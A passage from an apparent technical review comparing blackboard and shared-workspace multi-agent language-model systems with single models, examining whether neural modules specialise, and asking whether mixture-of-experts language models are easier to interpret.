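Shang contrasts GWA with a passive blackboard, which only stores data. Agents must keep checking the blackboard for relevant changes, and nothing makes them act unless a programmer has fixed a schedule or a person steps in. In GWA, the program sends each update to the agents and calls them. GWA therefore differs clearly from a simple pool of shared messages, but less from Hearsay-II, whose monitor queued the relevant knowledge sources whenever the board changed.

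Recent blackboard systems for language models also have ways of triggering agents. In Han and Zhang's (2025) *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, a control unit, itself a language model, reads the question, the board and a description of every agent in each round, then selects which agents act next. The selected agents read the whole board and add their messages. Some agents are experts generated for the question. Others have fixed roles, such as a planner, a critic, or a cleaner that deletes redundant messages. The cycle ends when a decider agent judges that the board contains a solution, or after four rounds, when the agents vote.

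*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions whose data lie somewhere in a large collection of files. Each helper agent studies one group of files in advance. The main agent broadcasts a request describing the data it needs, such as a table's likely column names and format, and each helper decides whether to respond based on whether its files are relevant. Replies go to a separate board that only the main agent can read, so that helpers do not influence one another.

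The two teams reached different conclusions about letting agents volunteer. When Han and Zhang removed the control unit and let agents respond as they saw fit, accuracy hardly changed, but the system used about three to four and a half times as many tokens. Salemi and colleagues found that volunteering scored higher than having a main agent assign tasks to helpers by name, with all four language models they tried. The results probably differ because Han and Zhang's agents all read the same board, so a controller can judge which agents are useful, whereas in the other system only the helpers have information about what their files contain.

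### Which older mechanisms have returned

Fan and Lan compared the older architectures in their catalogue with language-agent systems published up to 26 July 2026. They graded how fully a modern system implements each older mechanism, from D0, where only the idea or the label is similar, to D4, where experience changes how the mechanism behaves in future. GWA's version of LIDA's workspace received D3. It has a limited shared store, a selection step, a broadcast, and agents that write proposals back, all of which operate automatically when triggered.

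Unlike LIDA, GWA does not learn what to admit to its workspace. If the meta agent repeatedly selected confident but wrong answers, it would be just as likely to select them again, unless a lesson happened to return through the long-term database. Fan and Lan found systems that learn from results, such as DyLAN, but these learn which agents should take part or be connected. None of the systems they reviewed learned which contents to admit to a limited workspace for broadcast.

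They also found no equivalent of Hearsay-II's scheduler, which ranked waiting contributions by their likely value to the partial solution. General frameworks such as AutoGen share messages between agents without such a ranking. Han and Zhang's control unit comes closer because it responds to the state of the board, but it selects agents by their descriptions and does not rate partial solutions.

One person assigned the grades, and Fan and Lan call them provisional. A high grade also doesn't show that a system performs well. Fan and Lan propose comparing a system with learned admission against both GWA's selection step and a simple rule that keeps the top few items. If learned admission does no better, there would be little reason to bring it back.

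Two systems outside their review show how easily a design can omit this feature. In *CTM-AI*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a working version of the Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model that two of the team, Lenore and Manuel Blum, had derived from Baars's theory. In the formal model, an algorithm adjusts each processor's weight according to how its predictions turned out. The working version replaces this with text that accumulates in the processors' memories. *Cognibit* (2026), a design for a social game with language-model characters, does include a kind of learning. Each module bids a number for how important its content is, the highest bid above 0.7 wins, and the system raises the weights of modules that succeed consistently. But each weight applies to a whole module, so a successful module would gain influence for its bad messages as well as its good ones.

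### Results against a single model

CTM-AI's hub holds one item at a time. Each processor writes a short finding in English, some questions for other processors, and scores for its own relevance, confidence and surprise. The system adds these scores, with surprise counting for a fifth as much as the others, and picks a winner at random, favouring high totals. If the winning total is high enough, the system outputs that finding. Otherwise it broadcasts the finding and starts another round.

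The table compares the three measured systems with a single model on the same task. F1 combines the share of cases a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| System and task | Single model | Team with hub | Cost of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Zhang, six sets of knowledge, reasoning and maths questions | 80.1% correct (better of two models, reasoning step by step) | 81.7% | About 9,400 tokens per maths question; no figure for the single model |
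| Yu and colleagues, sarcasm in video clips | F1 of 71.7 | 72.2 | 9.7 model calls against 1 |
| Same system, humour in video clips | F1 of 70.8 | 72.1 | 17.0 calls against 1 |
| Same system, tasks that need several software tools | 32.9% passed | 62.9% | 12.5 calls against 5.2 |
| Same system, tasks on websites | 12.1% succeeded | 25.1% | 38.2 calls against 7.7 |
| Salemi and colleagues, data questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average score of 7.7% with all files in one prompt | 28.5% | 1.8 times the cost of assigning tasks by name |

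Han and Zhang report an average gain of 4.33 points over single models, but that average includes the weaker of their two models. The gain over the better model is 1.6 points, and on the harder maths set the better model alone beat the team by 76.4 to 72.8 per cent. A team made only of the better model reached 78.6 per cent on that set, while a team made only of the weaker model did worse than that model alone. They compare token use only with other multi-agent systems, which used 2.2 to 16.7 million tokens on the 500 maths questions, against 4.7 million for the blackboard.

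CTM-AI's gains were small where one model could already take in all the input, and large where the task involved many tools or steps. In the video tasks, each processor received only one of sound, picture or text, while the single model received all three. Switching off the broadcast lowered the sarcasm score by 3.5 points, which would leave the team below the single model. So exchanging messages helped, but mostly by recovering what was lost when the input was divided. This ablation is easier to interpret than one in a trained network, because the processors are ready-made models that never adapted to the hub. When Yu and colleagues built the team from a different model, it did worse than a single model on humour.

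Salemi and colleagues' single model was a weak baseline because it had to work with every file in its prompt. A fairer baseline is their version in which a search program picked five files for the main agent. That version scored 18.5 per cent. The blackboard cost 2.3 times as much and took about the same time.

A team also uses more computation than a single model, and this alone could explain some gains. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single models with five kinds of team on questions that required several linked facts. Each system had the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working out an answer. Except at the smallest budget, the single model was the best system or statistically tied with the best. For example, with 500 thinking tokens on one set of four-step questions, a DeepSeek model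 alone answered 38 per cent correctly, and the best team built from it answered 33 per cent correctly.

Their explanation uses a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single model can read, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the material that produced them, and a summary usually contains less. The theorem assumes that a single model uses all of C perfectly. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when the material is so long or noisy that it doesn't. None of their teams used a blackboard, but the prediction fits the results above, as the largest gains came from large file collections and long tool tasks. No one has yet run the blackboard systems in the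 table against a single model with an equal token budget.

Broadcasting itself uses many tokens. *Token Coherence* (2026) shows that token use grows with the product of the number of agents, the number of steps and the length of the shared text. Five agents that reread a 4,000-token document at each of ten steps use 200,000 tokens. The paper proposes resending a document only after it changes, so the same team would need at most about 28,000 tokens if the document changed twice. This works only if agents can do without the document in their prompts during most steps, and during those steps they are not receiving a broadcast.

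Modules can be much cheaper if they are not language models. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) used small programs that each watch for certain conditions and bid with a priority score. The highest bid goes to a controller, which finds the cheapest working sequence of tools and calls a language model only if no sequence works. Over 19 scenarios, the system was as accurate as a standard single agent and made 9 model calls, compared with the agent's 123. In one example, a customer requests a $15,000 refund while the payment service is down. The risk monitor bids 0.95 and the monitor for broken services bids 0.99, so the controller looks for another payment service. Unless the risk monitor gets another turn, its warning about the amount never reaches the controller.

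### What the log contains

A text hub produces a record that people can read without a decoder. A log of Salemi and colleagues' system would show what the main agent requested, which helpers replied, and which files and loading steps they recommended, which is enough to trace many errors. For example, the version that assigned tasks by name once gave 74 when the correct answer was 60, because its program had loaded a general measure of protein abundance from one file instead of the requested score from another.

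The hub's current contents are a poor substitute for such a log. Han and Zhang's cleaner deletes messages, and agents who disagree can argue in private spaces that the others can't read. GWA's short-term memory keeps each winning answer but not the rejected ones, the critic's scores or the meta agent's reason for its choice. When that memory grows too long, the program replaces it with a summary. In CTM-AI, processors with high scores form direct links and question one another without using the hub. Removing these links lowered performance on the sarcasm task by 3.9 points, slightly more than removing the broadcast did, so someone watching only the hub would miss communication that matters at least as much as the broadcast.

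Engineers can recover most of this because their program makes every call and can save every prompt and reply. They cannot recover the computation inside each model, and a message may not reflect the reasoning that produced it. Even the thinking text can be incomplete. Tran and Kiela found that the visible thoughts of Gemini models stopped growing well short of the requested thinking budget.

An agent that stays silent leaves even less to examine. In one of Salemi and colleagues' examples, three of eight helpers replied to a request, and those three happened to cover all the files needed. If a file had been missing, the board would not have shown whether a silent helper lacked it or had misjudged its own files.

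## Do separate modules learn separate jobs, and do they beat a single network?

The activity maps from Goyal and colleagues' digit experiment suggested that modules trained together had divided the work sensibly, but nobody knew the best division, so researchers couldn't measure how close the network came to it. In experiments with artificial tasks, researchers write the rules that generate the data, so they know how many jobs there are and can check whether each module has learned one. The networks are tiny compared with a language model, but researchers can train thousands of them and change one feature at a time.

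### Networks trained on known rules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 networks to compare modular and monolithic designs. In their simplest task, a network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that identifies the rule for combining them. Each rule has its own two constants:

y = α(c) × x₁ + β(c) × x₂

Suppose rule 1 multiplies the two inputs by 2 and 1 and adds the results, while rule 2 does the same with −1 and 3. For the inputs 4 and 5, the right answer is 13 under rule 1 and 11 under rule 2. A network with two modules could use one for each rule. The researchers also wrote rules suited to attention and to recurrent networks, where the rule can change at every step of a sequence.

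Three of the four systems compared are modular. Each outputs a weighted sum of its modules' answers, and the three differ in what sets the weights.

| System | What sets each module's weight |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, since one large network does all the work |
| Modular | The modules' own confidence scores, which they compute from the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular-op | A learned function that receives only the rule label |
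| Ground-truth modular | The researchers, who assign one module to each rule |

With enough capacity, each system in the table can compute everything the systems below it can. A monolithic network could therefore represent the perfectly divided solution, so any difference in performance comes from which solution training finds.

The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32, and the modular systems always had as many modules as there were rules. That favours modularity, because an engineer with a real task rarely knows the right number of modules. The networks also received new examples at every training step, so the experiment could not show whether modules help when data are scarce.

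The ground-truth system was usually the most accurate and learned faster. Its advantage was small with few rules and large with many. The ordinary modular system generally beat the monolithic one, but often by a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic network often matched or beat it. Results were similar when the test inputs covered a wider range of values or came in sequences of a different length.

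Mittal and colleagues also measured how the modules had divided the work. One group of measures detects collapse, in which some modules do little or nothing. The strictest looks only at the least-used module:

worst-case collapse = 1 − R × (share of the work done by the least-used module)

R is the number of rules, which equals the number of modules. If four modules each do a quarter of the work, the result is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. If one of them does only 5 per cent, the result is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8.

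A second group of measures detects overlap, in which several modules work on the same rule. One of these is

inverse mutual information = 1 − I(module; rule) / log R

where I measures how much the choice of module reveals about the rule. A score of 0 means that each module has its own rule. With two modules that each do 90 per cent of the work on one rule and 10 per cent on the other, the score is 0.47. If both contribute equally to both rules, it is 1. Researchers need both groups of measures, because a system that activated its modules at random would use them all equally and so show no collapse, but it would have no specialisation either.

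The trained modular systems scored poorly on both, and did worse as the number of rules increased. In one example, a module never became active and another covered two rules. Every input included the rule label, so the systems had the information they needed to divide the work. Even Modular-op, which could base its weights only on that label, did just slightly better. Training rewards correct answers, and many imperfect divisions of labour produce answers nearly as good as the ideal one.

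*On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a mathematical study of modules that compute linear functions, makes the same distinction. Designers can guarantee that the modules' outputs will combine, but not that the modules will specialise.

### Two modules with few connections

Mittal and colleagues gave every module the whole input. Giving modules different inputs and limiting what they can exchange might force them to divide the work. Béna and Goodman (2025) tested this in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, using two small recurrent networks, each given its own image of a handwritten digit. The correct answer was always one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether both were odd, both were even, or one was odd and one even. Each network could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit for odd or even.

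Each module had 25 neurons, so there were 25 × 25 = 625 possible connections in each direction. The researchers varied the fraction p that the network could use. They measured structural modularity with Q, which compares the density of connections inside modules with what a random network would have. For two equal modules with dense internal wiring,

Q = (1 − p) / (2 × (1 + p))

Q is 0 when every possible connection exists and 0.5 when the modules are completely separate.

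They measured specialisation in three ways. In probing, they froze the trained network and trained a new one to identify each digit from a single module's activity. In ablation, they switched off a module and measured how much harder it became to identify each digit. Third, they checked whether a module's activity stayed similar when one digit stayed the same and the other changed. They converted each result to a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, then subtracted each module's score for the second digit from its score for the first. For example, if the probe identifies the first digit from a module's activity 91 per cent of the time and the second 19 per cent of the time, the module scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, since guessing is right 10 per cent of the time. If the probe identified the second digit 82 per cent of the time, the module would score only 0.1.

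All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, a level that researchers would call very modular. They rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. This is probably because, by the formula, a Q of 0.4 still leaves about 69 connections in each direction, far more than the task needs to carry one bit. The wiring diagram would show two distinct modules, but each would hold a good deal of information about both digits.

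Specialisation also changed while the network was processing an input. Béna and Goodman controlled when the modules could communicate. With many connections, specialisation fell as soon as communication began, and it kept falling when the pictures were noisy, which made continued communication useful. When one digit appeared before the other, the module that had not yet received its own digit began to represent the one that had already appeared, so a label such as "the first-digit module" could be right at one step and wrong a few steps later.

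This makes these measures hard to use on a system with a hub. After a broadcast, probing would find the same information in every module, even if only one module could have worked it out. To find out what each module contributes, researchers would have to probe before the broadcast, or block the broadcast and see what each module can still do.

### Training that produces specialised modules

Engineers can also build specialisation into the training objective. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks trained with a penalty for letting the activity of one group of neurons reveal much about another's. The groups took on different functions, whereas neurons in networks trained without the penalty responded to mixtures of signals, even on a task made up of two independent memory problems. The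 groups specialised in function before their wiring separated, though designers of modular systems usually expect the reverse.

A penalty on wiring can also work if it is strong enough. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, gave each neuron a position on a plane and made long connections more expensive:

cost = λ × the sum over all connections of log((d − dₛ) × |w| + 1)

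Here w is a connection's strength, d is the distance it covers, dₛ adjusts how much distance matters compared with strength, and λ sets the weight of the whole penalty. The logarithm favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. If distance is ignored, two connections of strength 1 add 1.39 to the penalty, while one of strength 2 adds 1.10. The training procedure also swapped the positions of neurons when this reduced the penalty, so neurons that worked together ended up near each other.

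The networks chose moves for an agent in small grid worlds. In two worlds the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, and in the third it had to go to the correct one of two keys. The training did not specify how to divide the task, but the networks developed a module for each axis of movement, such as left–right and up–down. Soligo and colleagues checked what the modules did by overwriting a module's weights with large negative numbers, which in effect switched it off. This reduced forward and backward moves by 83 per cent in one network and up and down moves by 95 per cent in another. In the obstacle worlds the agent then succeeded less often, but its remaining moves did not become more likely to end in failure.

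They also reversed the sign of a module's weights, so that it still ran but gave wrong outputs. In the three-dimensional obstacle world, this did more harm than switching the module off, reducing the success rate by an average of 73 per cent, compared with 36 per cent.

At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, success rates fell by 11.4 and 12.5 per cent in the obstacle worlds, but by only 0.8 per cent in the key world. Training took 17 per cent longer, but the final networks had 89 to 96.5 per cent fewer parameters, which made them easier to understand even without modules. A network trained to play Pong with this method developed only one module, but its few remaining connections showed that it relied heavily on the opponent's position. The researchers removed that input and retrained the network, and its performance fell only slightly.

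In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) produced modules by adding noise to each neuron's activity during training. The networks were trained to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. Networks with no noise, or with noise of a constant size, mixed the four inputs. When the noise grew with a neuron's activity, the connections separated into four groups, one for each function.

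A network can compute its first output from the first input alone, or it can add contributions from the other inputs that cancel out. The two solutions give identical answers until noise disturbs the cancellation, so noise makes mixing costly. The researchers replaced the noise with a penalty that has the same effect:

penalty = the sum over all neurons of (activity)² × (sum of its squared outgoing weights)

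A neuron with activity 3 and outgoing weights 1 and 2 adds 9 × (1 + 4) = 45 to the penalty. A neuron whose outgoing weights are close to zero adds almost nothing, so training does not silence it permanently, whereas a penalty on activity alone can. The usual penalty on weight size produced no modules, because it is no larger for a network that mixes signals in one layer and separates them in the next than for one that keeps them apart throughout.

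When the task required combining two of the inputs at the start, the network combined them in its first layer and kept the signals separate after that. When the task required the combination at the end, only the last layer performed it. The network's structure therefore reflected where the four jobs overlapped as well as how they divided. But the method worked much less well with the tanh and sigmoid functions, which flatten out for large inputs. Strong noise made the modules clearer but increased the errors.

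### Modules in networks that nobody divided

Some modular structure appears without any special training. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) split trained networks into 12 clusters of neurons and measured how separate the clusters were. For each cluster, they divided the strength of its connections to other clusters by the total strength of its connections, then added the 12 results. If a fifth of every cluster's connection strength led outside it, the total would be 12 × 0.2 = 2.4. Fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, so most of the connection strength ran between clusters.

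Training usually lowered the score. However, a network with a few strong weights and many weak ones can look clustered by accident, so the researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer and measured again. All six large image classifiers from other researchers were more clustered than nearly all their shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks depended on the training method. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, made clusters more likely in fully connected networks. This fits the later noise experiments, because the noise from dropout grows with a neuron's activity.

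Filan and colleagues also tried tasks that seemed to need two separate processes. The network received two small pictures side by side. In one version, both pictures belonged to the same category, so either was enough. In the other, the network had to add the two category numbers and give the last digit. Networks that learned the addition task were more clustered relative to their shuffled copies, but their raw clustering scores were no better. Adding a penalty also made a small network more clustered, with little loss of accuracy.

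The clusters come from the weights alone, so they are evidence only of structural modularity. Given Béna and Goodman's result, we can't assume that a cluster has a job of its own.

Conversely, a network can keep two tasks separate even when its neurons seem to show no division. Suppose one task depends on the sum of two neurons' activities and another on the difference. With activities of 3 and 1, the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. Switching off either neuron damages both tasks. But changing the activities to 1 and −1 disables only the first task, because the sum becomes zero while the difference stays at 2. The tasks share both neurons but use separate directions in the network's activity.

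In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such directions. They first tried to assign each neuron to one task or the other, then allowed a rotation of the network's activity, as in the example above, and finally a more general linear transformation. At each step, they tested for a double dissociation, in which switching off one part harms only the first task and switching off the other harms only the second.

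In recurrent networks with tanh activations, the index of double dissociation for two unrelated tasks was 0.00 when neurons were sorted individually, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a general transformation. Networks with softplus, which doesn't flatten out for large inputs, already scored 0.59 for individual neurons. The activation function therefore affects whether jobs line up with neurons, as it did in Qian and colleagues' experiments. Some of the tanh networks they found to be less modular may have separated their tasks along other directions, but their method would not have detected this because it groups neurons by their connections.

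Saha and colleagues found similar separations between the content and style of pictures in image models, and between grammar and meaning in small language models. This evidence is weaker because they did not switch anything off. They checked whether pictures or sentences that lay close together in each part of the activity shared the expected property. This shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the model uses them separately. The method also requires researchers to specify the two functions in advance, and some useful information remains outside both parts.

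These results don't invalidate the findings about designed modules. Béna and Goodman's probes used the activity of a whole module, so they did not require individual neurons to specialise. A module also gives an engineer a channel to close, whereas control through a separable direction requires the engineer to know the right transformation and apply it while the network runs.

### When wiring predicts function

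Béna and Goodman varied the inputs, the size of the modules and the connections between them to find when structure produces specialisation. Separate inputs made the greatest difference. When each module received only its own digit, specialisation could break down mainly through the connections between modules, and the modules specialised more when there were fewer of them. When both modules received both digits, the number of neurons mattered more than the connections, and the modules specialised once they were too small for either to recognise both digits alone.

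The two jobs also had to be different. When the two digits were often the same, specialisation disappeared, because knowing one digit revealed a lot about the other. Modules specialised more when they received letters from two separate sets, because learning to recognise one set helped little with the other. Engineers therefore have more reason to expect specialisation from a camera module and a microphone module than from two modules that both process camera images.

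Specialisation also depended on how the network produced its answer. In one design, each module proposed an answer and the network used the one with the strongest signal. One module often became the main decision-maker, so it needed information about both digits. Specialisation was greater when both modules fed a common output, and greater still when their signals first passed through a layer of only five neurons. That layer had limited capacity, like a hub, but it sent nothing back to the modules, so the result does not address broadcast.

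A module must also be capable of doing its job. Qian and colleagues built networks with four separate modules, followed by three layers that could mix the modules' outputs. When the modules were only one layer deep, the later layers did part of the calculation. When the modules had two or more layers, they did nearly all of it, even if the mixed part was made deeper. In a network with a hub, part of a module's job could likewise move elsewhere if the module is too simple, even when it receives the right inputs.

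These conditions come from networks with two to four modules. They are hardest to meet in systems like the shared workspace, where modules have similar inputs and communicate through a wide channel, and easier to meet in VanRullen's systems, which join frozen image and language networks that already have different inputs and jobs.

### When modules improve accuracy

The average gain in Mittal and colleagues' experiment was small, but it varied widely between tasks. Modules help most when a task consists of many distinct operations and each module specializes in one. The advantage can be even larger when a system must handle combinations of inputs it was not trained on.

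Qian and colleagues showed this with a function of two inputs that has a bell-shaped graph:

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−(x₁² + x₂²) / (2σ²))

where σ sets the width of the bell. This looks like a function that needs both inputs together, but a network can square each input separately, add the results and then apply one more function to the total. They trained networks only on points where x₁ and x₂ had the same sign, then tested them on points where the signs differed.

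The experiment compared three designs. One had a separate module for each input, one was fully connected, and one mixed the inputs in its first layer and then passed them through the same bottleneck as the modular network. Only the modular network was about as accurate on new points as on the training points. Each of its modules had learned to square one input, up to a scale factor. The other two networks fitted the training points but made much larger errors on new ones. The bottleneck was therefore not enough by itself, and the inputs also had to be kept separate before reaching it.

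The same pattern appeared with randomly chosen wave functions in place of the bell. However, in about two or three of 20 runs on the bell-shaped task, the modular network found a different function that fitted the training data equally well but gave wrong answers in the untested region. A network can therefore divide a task correctly among its modules and still learn a wrong rule inside them.

The researchers built these modules in advance, and the inputs matched the structure of the task exactly. The same separation would have been a handicap if the task had depended on the product of the inputs in a way that separate modules could not represent. Forced separation can also reduce accuracy when modules need to exchange more than their channel allows. As Béna and Goodman added connections to their networks, accuracy rose and specialisation fell. Specialisation also does not guarantee that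 a network will reuse its modules. They point to earlier studies in which networks developed specialised parts but did not always recombine them to solve new problems.

Letting a network discover the right modules from data is possible but can be expensive. Qian and colleagues found that the number of training examples their penalty needed grew exponentially with the number of separate functions in the task. To learn that the second input has no effect on the first output, a network must see examples that lie close together and differ in the second input. As inputs multiply, the space between examples grows, and the number needed to fill it is roughly proportional to

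D × mᴰ

where D is the number of inputs and m is the number of examples needed to cover one input. If m is 5, four inputs need about 2,500 examples and eight need about 3.1 million. A learner that already knew the division would have to solve only a set of one-input problems, and about 5 examples could be enough, because each example carries a value for every input.

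## Are mixture-of-experts language models easier to interpret than dense ones?

Small networks trained on artificial tasks rarely divided the work cleanly among modules unless their designers forced them to. Mixture-of-experts language models are far larger and companies already use them widely, so they are a good test of whether modules learn functions that people can name in practice. In these models, a learned router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks called experts, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters on every token.

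Developers adopted the mixture-of-experts design to save computation, and researchers disagree about whether it also makes models easier to understand. One team found that neurons inside experts tend to respond to a single concept, while another found that the router sends unrelated kinds of text to the same expert.

### How the router works

A transformer layer has two parts: attention, and a feed-forward network that then processes each token position separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with N smaller ones, the experts. For a token with vector x, the router multiplies x by a learned table Wr to get one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

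g = softmax(Wr × x)

y = the sum over the k experts with the highest weights of gᵢ × Eᵢ(x)

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and y is what the layer adds to the residual stream. If k is 2, only the two highest-scoring experts run. Some models then rescale those experts' weights to add up to 1.

Mixture-of-experts models save computation by running only some of their experts for each token. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, has about 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token, because the router picks 8 of 64 experts in each layer. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites earlier work in which models used only 2 to 15 per cent of their parameters for each input.

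Left to itself, the router tends to settle on a few experts, and the rest get too little training. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty:

penalty = α × N × the sum over all experts of fᵢ × Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If four experts share the tokens and the router's weight equally, N times the sum is 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. If one expert gets all the tokens and all the router's weight, it is 4. The penalty therefore pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, regardless of their content.

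### Modules without a competitive hub

Experts count as modules because each has its own parameters and affects the rest of the model only through what it adds to the residual stream. The attention layers are not split into experts.

The router's arithmetic looks much like the selection step in Goyal and colleagues' shared workspace, where modules produce messages and then compete to get them into the hub. The router instead chooses which experts run, so the others produce nothing. The chosen experts' outputs all go into the residual stream, which has no small set of slots to compete for. These outputs aren't broadcast to the other experts in the layer, which have either run already or been skipped. Only later layers can read them, and other token positions can get them only through attention.

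Mixture-of-experts models can therefore help show whether modules have functions that people can name, but not whether a hub makes a system's messages easier to read.

### Probing the neurons

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones. They tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), 20 features of computer code and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit.

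K-sparse probing measures how many neurons it takes to detect a concept. For the concept "verb", the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of them verbs. They found the k neurons whose average activity differed most between verbs and other tokens, then trained a simple classifier to recognise verbs from those neurons alone. A concept the classifier can detect from one neuron is concentrated there, while one that takes 64 is spread out. They repeated this for every layer of the dense models and every expert of the mixture-of-experts models, and kept the best result for each concept.

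Neurons in experts did better than neurons in dense models in all four categories. With k = 1, the best experts often had near-perfect F1 scores while dense models scored poorly, and the gap narrowed as k grew. OLMoE also scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token, so the advantage does not come from greater computation. Scores were higher in models that run a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of them, had noticeably lower scores than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6 per cent.

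*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) reports a similar gap for features related to personalising a model's answers, again using probes on the best layer. Those features were also more cleanly separated from the rest of the model in mixture-of-experts models than in dense models of the same family, but less cleanly in Mixtral than in a Llama model of similar active size.

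### Does picking the best expert favour the result?

For each concept, the researchers have one candidate per layer of a dense model (16 to 36 in the models tested) and one for every expert in every layer of a mixture-of-experts model.

| Model | Experts run per token, in each layer | Share run | Layers × experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 25% | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 13% | 768 |
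| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 13% | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 6 of 66 | 9% | 1,848 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 of 65 | 6% | 3,055 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6% | 6,144 |

The best of 1,024 noisy measurements is usually higher than the best of 32, even if the things measured are equally good. The measurements on experts are also noisier because they use fewer tokens. Herbst and colleagues tested each probe on a quarter of its tokens, and for an expert they counted only the tokens routed to it. A dense layer gets about 1,250 test tokens per concept, while an expert that receives an eighth of them gets about 156.

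If every probe in both models had a true accuracy of 80 per cent, chance alone would make the scores vary by about 1 percentage point for the dense layers and 3 for the experts. The best of 32 dense layers would appear to score about 82 per cent, and the best of 1,024 experts about 90. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because it assumes that the probes' errors are unrelated and that experts receive equal shares of the tokens. But Herbst and colleagues describe only training and test samples. Using a separate sample to choose the best layer or expert would have removed the experts' advantage from having more candidates.

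Counting only routed tokens may also raise the experts' scores. The researchers balanced the tokens before the router divided them, so each expert's tokens may be unbalanced. If 95 per cent of the tokens that reach one expert are verbs, a classifier that always answers "verb" has an F1 of 0.97 without using any neuron. Unless the researchers rebalanced the tokens for each expert, some high scores may reflect the router's sorting, which is real and useful but isn't evidence about neurons.

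The trend towards cleaner neurons in sparser models has the same weakness. In the table, the models that run the smallest share of their experts also have the most candidates, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of having more candidates.

Selection can explain some of the gap between mixture-of-experts and dense models, but nobody has measured how much, so the neuron result may still hold. The result does support the narrower claim that, for most of the concepts tested, a mixture-of-experts model has at least one expert where a single neuron separates the concept well from the other tokens sent there. That could help somebody build a detector for a known concept. It doesn't show whether a typical neuron has one meaning, which is what matters for understanding the whole model. Probing randomly chosen experts would be a better test, as would dividing each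 dense layer into as many groups of neurons as the mixture-of-experts model has experts.

### Toy models with known concepts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, avoided the selection problem by examining every concept in very small networks. Each network was trained to compress 100 numbers, most of them zero, into a smaller hidden layer and then rebuild them. Each number stood for one concept, so the researchers knew exactly what the network had to store.

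They measured superposition as the number of concepts per hidden dimension:

features per dimension = the sum of all squared weights / number of hidden dimensions

Each concept that the network stores at full strength adds about 1 to the sum. A hidden layer with 20 dimensions that stores 50 concepts at full strength scores about 50/20, or 2.5, and a score above 1 means superposition. For a mixture-of-experts network, the score is the average of the experts' scores, weighted by how much the router used each expert.

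The dense network had 20 hidden dimensions. The mixture-of-experts networks had the same total, divided into 4 experts of 5 dimensions, 10 of 2, or 20 of 1. The dense network had the most superposition, and the superposition score fell towards 1 as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues explained that every concept in a dense network can interfere with every other, while a concept sent to one expert competes for space only with the others sent there.

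The dense network stored more concepts and rebuilt its input more accurately at every level of sparsity because it used superposition, though the gap in accuracy shrank as the number of experts grew. Despite this result, the paper's abstract suggests that mixture-of-experts models may be more interpretable without losing performance. The experiment's comparison is somewhat unfair to the mixture-of-experts networks, which ran only a fifth to a quarter of their experts on each input.

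In the paper, "monosemantic" means free of superposition, which is a weaker condition than one concept per neuron. Saha and colleagues showed that a network can keep two jobs largely separate even when both use the same neurons. So these results support the idea that routing reduces interference, but they don't show that individual neurons become readable.

Many experts also stored no concept free of superposition. Across 100 networks of ten experts each, this was true of 461 of the 1,000 experts, and of 335 when the router's starting weights gave each expert its own group of concepts. Experts that did store such a concept usually received the inputs where it mattered. With the standard starting weights, an expert with one such concept handled about 10 per cent of all inputs, but 67 per cent of those where that concept appeared alone.

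The concepts in these toy-model experiments were independent of one another, unlike the topics of real text. The experiments therefore can't show whether a router would send related or unrelated concepts to the same expert.

### Naming whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe what each expert does. They ran two million tokens through the models and measured each expert's effect on the residual stream as the length of its output vector times its routing weight. A language model then read 20 passages in which the expert had its largest effects, along with the words the expert had made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence description. A second language model used the description to sort 20 new passages, half from where the same expert had its largest effects and half from other experts in the layer.

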